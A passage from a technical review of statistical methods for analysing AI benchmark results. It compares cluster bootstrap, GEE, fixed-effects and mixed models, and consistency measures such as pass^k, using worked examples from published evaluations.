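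*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that includes this test and enumerates every sign pattern when there are 12 questions or fewer. The library also offers McNemar's test, which counts the questions that only one of two agents passed. It suits one trial per agent and question. With repeated trials, the analyst would first have to reduce each agent's trials on a question to a single result, because the test treats all pairs as independent. *Knowledge After Collapse* uses McNemar's test for its paired comparisons, a question-clustered bootstrap for rates and differences, and a GEE for its pooled odds ratio.

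Differences between models can be harder to detect when their answers aren't paired by question, as in Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU. Only the models' overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to treat their answers as unrelated. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest gap was 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.37. If two models' answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the doctoral exam study implied, the standard error would be 0.26. All three gaps would then probably be significant.

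### Resampling whole questions

The cluster bootstrap resamples the benchmark's $n$ questions with replacement, keeping all the trials on each, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, describes a version that averages each question's trials first. This version therefore estimates the average over questions, with each question counting equally even if some have more trials than others.

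The cluster bootstrap is closely related to GEE for regression coefficients. *ClusterBootstrap*, an R package by Deen and de Rooij (2019), fits an ordinary regression to each resample. The coefficients are those of a GEE with an independence structure, and only the method of calculating their uncertainty differs. Deen and de Rooij cite simulations by Cheng and colleagues in which bootstrap intervals had better coverage than robust GEE intervals for pass-or-fail outcomes and counts.

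The evidence on the bootstrap with few clusters is mixed. Deen and de Rooij cite two papers that found it understates the variance in this case, and a third that recommends it over GEE and linear mixed models when there are ten clusters or fewer and the analyst doubts the assumed correlations and distributions. For a simple average, the bootstrap has the same small-sample bias as the uncorrected sandwich variance, so it has no advantage over a corrected sandwich variance used with a t distribution.

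When a benchmark has few questions, a bootstrap interval can depend on just one of them. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, published in October 2026, reports that its best model passed 98.7% of 75 attempts, with an interval from 96.0% to 100%. The model failed once. Each resample draws 15 tasks, and 36% of resamples leave out the task with that failure and so score 100%. The lower limit of 96.0% is the score when that task appears three times. On the log-odds scale, the resamples that score 100% would have no finite estimate.

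If an agent passes every trial or fails every trial, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does the sandwich interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial cluster to the data, which gives the interval some width because some resamples include that cluster. The same paper describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples clusters and then the observations inside each one. This gives wider intervals, which the paper attributes to random variation at both levels.

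For repeated trials, the hierarchical bootstrap makes the interval slightly too wide. The spread of the question averages already includes noise from individual trials, so redrawing the trials counts that noise twice. In the earlier example with 100 questions, five trials each and a standard error of 0.040, the hierarchical bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.042.

The cluster bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for statistics that are not regression coefficients. An evaluator can use it for a ratio of success rates, the chance that all of several attempts succeed, or the share of resamples in which an agent ranks first.

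### A coefficient for every question

A regression with question fixed effects includes an indicator for every question except one, so it compares agents only within questions. In a balanced linear regression, the coefficient for an agent equals the average paired difference.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* uses this method for its main regression, with standard errors clustered by task and a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. Across 16 local configurations, giving the model a workspace where it could run code and revise its files raised the success rate by 32 percentage points (interval 20 to 43), compared with one-shot generation from the prompt alone. Adding a summary of the input files to the one-shot prompt raised it by 10 points (interval 1 to 19). Every configuration attempted every task equally often in every condition, so a linear GEE with an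 independence structure would give the same two estimates.

Clustered standard errors are still needed with fixed effects. In the earlier comparison with 100 questions, five trials per agent and $\rho_b=0.3$, the correct standard error of the difference is 0.043, but the ordinary formula gives about 0.023 after question indicators are added. The ordinary formula assumes that the difference between the agents is the same on every question, so it treats any variation in that difference across questions as random noise between trials.

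Logistic regression with question indicators can also exaggerate the difference between agents, however many questions there are. Suppose two agents attempt each question once, and A's log-odds of passing are always 1 higher than B's. When exactly one of them passes a question, it is A with probability 73%. For each such question, the regression fits success rates that add up to 1, so the agents' fitted log-odds are $\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, where $\beta$ is the estimated difference between them. A's fitted success rate matches the 73% only if $\beta/2=1$, so the regression estimates a difference of 2 instead of 1.

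The bias shrinks as the number of trials per question grows, so it should be small in the data-engineering study, where each task has 240 attempts. With few trials, conditional logistic regression avoids the bias by comparing the agents only within questions that have both passes and failures. In the example it gives $\log(0.73/0.27)=1$. Neither version uses questions on which every trial has the same result. Neither can estimate the effect of a feature that never varies within a question, such as the presence of a figure.

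### Why marginal and question-specific odds ratios differ

A logistic mixed model also gives each question its own effect, but it draws these effects from a common distribution:

$$\log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}}=x_{ik}'\beta+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the question effects on the log-odds scale, whereas the earlier $\tau^2$ was a variance of success rates. The coefficient $\beta$ compares agents on the same question, while a GEE coefficient compares their success rates after averaging over questions.

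Suppose agent B has log-odds 1 higher than agent A on every question, and $\tau=2$. On a question that A passes 50% of the time, B passes 73% of the time, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7. But many questions are so easy or so hard that B's advantage hardly changes the success rate. Averaged over all questions, the success rates are 50% for A and 65% for B, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. Both odds ratios are correct, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

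A standard approximation for the relation between the coefficients is

$$\beta_{\text{marginal}}\approx\frac{\beta_{\text{mixed}}}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\tau^2}}$$

The approximation replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, stretched to nearly the same shape, because averaging a cumulative normal curve over normal question effects gives another one. The constant 0.346 comes from this stretching. With $\tau=2$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2.384}=1.54$, so a mixed-model coefficient of 1.0 becomes about 0.65, close to the 0.61 found by averaging the success rates numerically.

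The within-question correlation provides another approximation, which doesn't require normal question effects. Raising the log-odds on every question by a small amount $\delta$ raises the success rate on question $i$ by $p_i(1-p_i)\delta$. The average of this over questions, divided by $p(1-p)$, is the change in the marginal log-odds. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the trial variance within questions and $p(1-p)$ is the total variance, so their ratio is $1-\rho$:

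$$\beta_{\text{marginal}}\approx(1-\rho)\,\beta_{\text{mixed}}$$

In the example $\rho$ is 0.39, which again gives 0.61. The ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so marginal coefficients there would be from about 70% down to 23% of the question-specific ones. Odds ratios from a GEE and a mixed model are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark. An analyst can average the mixed model's predictions over its question effects to get success rates comparable with those from a GEE.

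The random effects must also match the design. Mandujano Reyes uses a random effect for each passage and another for each question within it, and points out that the question effect captures the pairing between models. These two effects are enough with one trial per model and question. With repeated trials, the analyst should add a random effect for each combination of question and agent. Without it, a linear mixed model makes the same mistake as question fixed effects with ordinary standard errors. In the example above, it gives a standard error of 0.023 instead of 0.043.

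In the conference slides *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) analyse three language models that each attempted 25 programming questions three times. Answers are scored as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and the statistical model has one random effect per question. The estimated odds of a better score are 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1. The slides label the interval for this ratio, 0.92 to 3.26, as 95%, but the p-value of 0.156 implies that it is a 90% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.7, and even that may be too narrow if some questions suit one language model better than another.

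A Bayesian version of the same model gives a 92.1% probability that Claude is better. This probability is easier to explain than a p-value, but it depends on the prior and on the same single random effect.

### The case for marginal models

In *To GEE or Not to GEE*, Hubbard, Ahern and colleagues (2010) compare marginal and random-effects models for studies of neighbourhoods and health, where neighbourhoods correspond to questions and residents to trials. They favour marginal models, mainly because the random effects are unobserved. Many combinations of a random-effects distribution and a within-neighbourhood model imply the same distribution of observed data, so it is impossible to tell from the data which combination is right, even with a larger sample.

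With four trials per benchmark question, the probability of each number of passes depends only on the averages of $p_i$, $p_i^2$, $p_i^3$ and $p_i^4$, where $p_i$ is the probability of passing question $i$. An evaluator therefore can't distinguish two distributions of difficulty that share these averages, even by adding more questions. More trials per question would reveal more of the distribution.

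Their second argument is that a marginal regression estimates something definite even when it is only approximately right, which they consider the usual case. It estimates the coefficients one would get by fitting the same regression to the whole population. They illustrate this by simulating 100 units with 100 observations each, where the predictor's effect depends on the unit's random effect. The GEE came close to the best approximation of the true average curve. A mixed model that left out this dependence gave a misleading curve, even after averaging over its random effects.

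Hubbard and colleagues also list exceptions to their preference. Robust standard errors are unreliable with few clusters, and estimating the variance between neighbourhoods requires a mixed model. Hua and Lian cite the paper by Hubbard and colleagues to justify choosing a GEE with eight tasks.

Subramanian and O'Malley replied in the same journal issue, calling the comparison between mixed and marginal approaches futile. They argue that the two approaches suit different questions, and that researchers need a mixed model when differences between neighbourhoods are part of the question. Hubbard and colleagues partly agree, saying that the choice should be straightforward once the researcher has stated the estimand and accepted the assumptions.

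The objection to mixed models is weaker for comparing agents than for neighbourhood studies. Each neighbourhood has only one crime rate, so the estimated effect of crime rate within a neighbourhood depends entirely on the assumed distribution of the random effects. Agents normally attempt the same questions, so they can be compared directly within each question. For features of questions, such as whether they have a figure, the objection is as strong as in neighbourhood studies, because these features don't vary within a question.

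A mixed model serves better when evaluators stop running a question once the language model has passed it. Stopping this way biases a GEE, and weighting cannot remove the bias. If the mixed model is correct, its likelihood remains valid, because the decision to stop depends only on scores the analyst has.

### What evaluation studies have compared

The main studies that recommend mixed or Bayesian models for language model benchmarks did not compare them with GEE. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models can correctly estimate accuracy on new questions, with less uncertainty than regression-free methods. NIST's summary of the report compares the mixed models with simple averages and these regression-free methods. Some of the gain in precision probably comes from assuming a distribution for the question effects, which a GEE does not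 do.

Luettgau and colleagues compare hierarchical Bayesian models with t-tests and ordinary standard errors. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling the items gives 78%, while their model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domain scores. They present the pooled figure as an overestimate, but the two figures estimate different quantities. Averaging the two domain scores would also give about 66%, without a Bayesian model.

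The uncertainty of the overall estimate depends heavily on the prior for the standard deviation between domains, because two domains provide very little information about that standard deviation. The prior has a scale of only 0.1, while the two domains are 1.8 apart in log-odds.

They also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies within the other's. That rule is unsafe, because a model tested on few questions has a wide interval that could contain almost any other. *Knowledge After Collapse* instead uses two one-sided tests, which support equivalence only if the difference is demonstrably smaller than a stated margin.

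Their results on GAIA are more informative. Four models attempted the 165 tasks up to ten times at each reasoning setting, and on most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model fitted these scores better than a binomial model with a shared effect for each task, because it also lets the success rate vary for each combination of task, model and setting. Some tasks are therefore much easier for one model than its overall ability would suggest. A sandwich variance clustered by task allows for this pattern without modelling it.

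Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report a similar result on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. They start from a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the question's difficulty. They then let each success rate vary around that prediction, with a concentration parameter $\kappa$ controlling how much. In a beta-binomial model, this adds a correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$ between trials by the same agent on the same question. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit and hardly changed the rankings, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

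*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to testing GEE. It compares naive intervals, an item-level bootstrap, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering and agent benchmarks. A cluster bootstrap of ordinary regression coefficients would be nearly the same as a GEE with an independence structure.

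On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This does not show that they were more accurate, because Bayesian models pull estimates towards each other and towards the prior, which makes them more stable whether or not the values they move towards are right.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example where this pull helps. Two models differ in performance over three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference runs from −0.059 to 0.010. Because it includes zero, the data are consistent with equal performance, but they don't establish it. A beta-binomial hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduces the noise from the small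 task and detects the difference. This improvement depends on the prior information being right.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* combined the cluster bootstrap, paired differences, fixed effects and signed-rank tests, but did not use a GEE. Direct comparisons of GEEs with other methods on language model data come mainly from studies that fitted a GEE for another purpose, such as Arslan's check, in which all four specifications gave null results. The published evidence supports mixed models over methods that ignore clustering, but does not show that mixed models estimate average success rates better than a GEE.

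### What the mean success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same mean can differ greatly in consistency. If one always passes half the questions and always fails the rest, the chance that it passes a random question five times in a row is 50%. If another has an even chance on every question, it is 3%. The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the average of $p_i^k$ over questions, and the unbiased estimate from $K$ trials, $s_i$ of them passes, is

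$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\binom{s_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ trials in which every trial passed. If an agent passes three of four trials on a question, three of the six pairs contain two passes, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 0.50. Squaring the pass rate would give 0.56, and this method overestimates on average.

For two attempts, the mean and the within-question correlation are enough:

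$$\text{pass}^2=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Mustahsan and colleagues imagined two agents, both with a mean success rate of 73%. The agents' ICCs are 0.66 and 0.30, so their pass^2 values are 66% and 59%. For more than two attempts, pass^k depends on the whole distribution of success rates.

Ranking models by consistency instead of mean pass rate can reverse their order. In the data-engineering study, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 80.0% of its attempts and a 4-billion-parameter one passed 77.3%. But the smaller model passed all five attempts (the criterion for pass^5) on 10 of the 15 tasks, compared with 9 for the larger. A difference of one task is too small to establish which model is more consistent. Estimating pass^5 by raising the mean pass rate to the fifth power would be a larger error, giving the smaller model 28% instead of 67%.

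An evaluator can bootstrap questions to get an interval for pass^k, or compare two agents using the paired differences of their question-level values. A GEE can also estimate pass^k if each row is a set of $k$ trials, scored 1 if all of them passed and 0 otherwise, and all the sets from one question are in the same cluster.

Consistency is only one aspect of reliability. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton to a draft NIST guideline, argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, measured with twelve reliability metrics.

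The mean also doesn't show which questions an agent can answer. In the data-engineering study, the effect of summarising the input files varied widely between tasks. Among the 11 Qwen configurations, success rose by 62 points on a task that involved matching places to transport stops, but fell from 51% to 25% on a task that required a validation script, because models that knew the field names could describe a validator without running one.

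A GEE does not estimate the difficulty of each question, so an evaluator looking for broken or uninformative questions needs a mixed model or at least a table of pass rates by question. A mixed model estimates each question's difficulty and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. In a linear version, the estimate for a question with $K$ trials lies a fraction $K\rho/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ of the way from the overall mean to the question's own pass rate. For agent A in the invented benchmark, with four trials per question and an ICC of 0.49, this fraction is 0.79, so the estimated success rate on question 6, which A failed four times, is 12% instead of zero. Keller and colleagues use difficulty estimates like these to examine how benchmarks are built.
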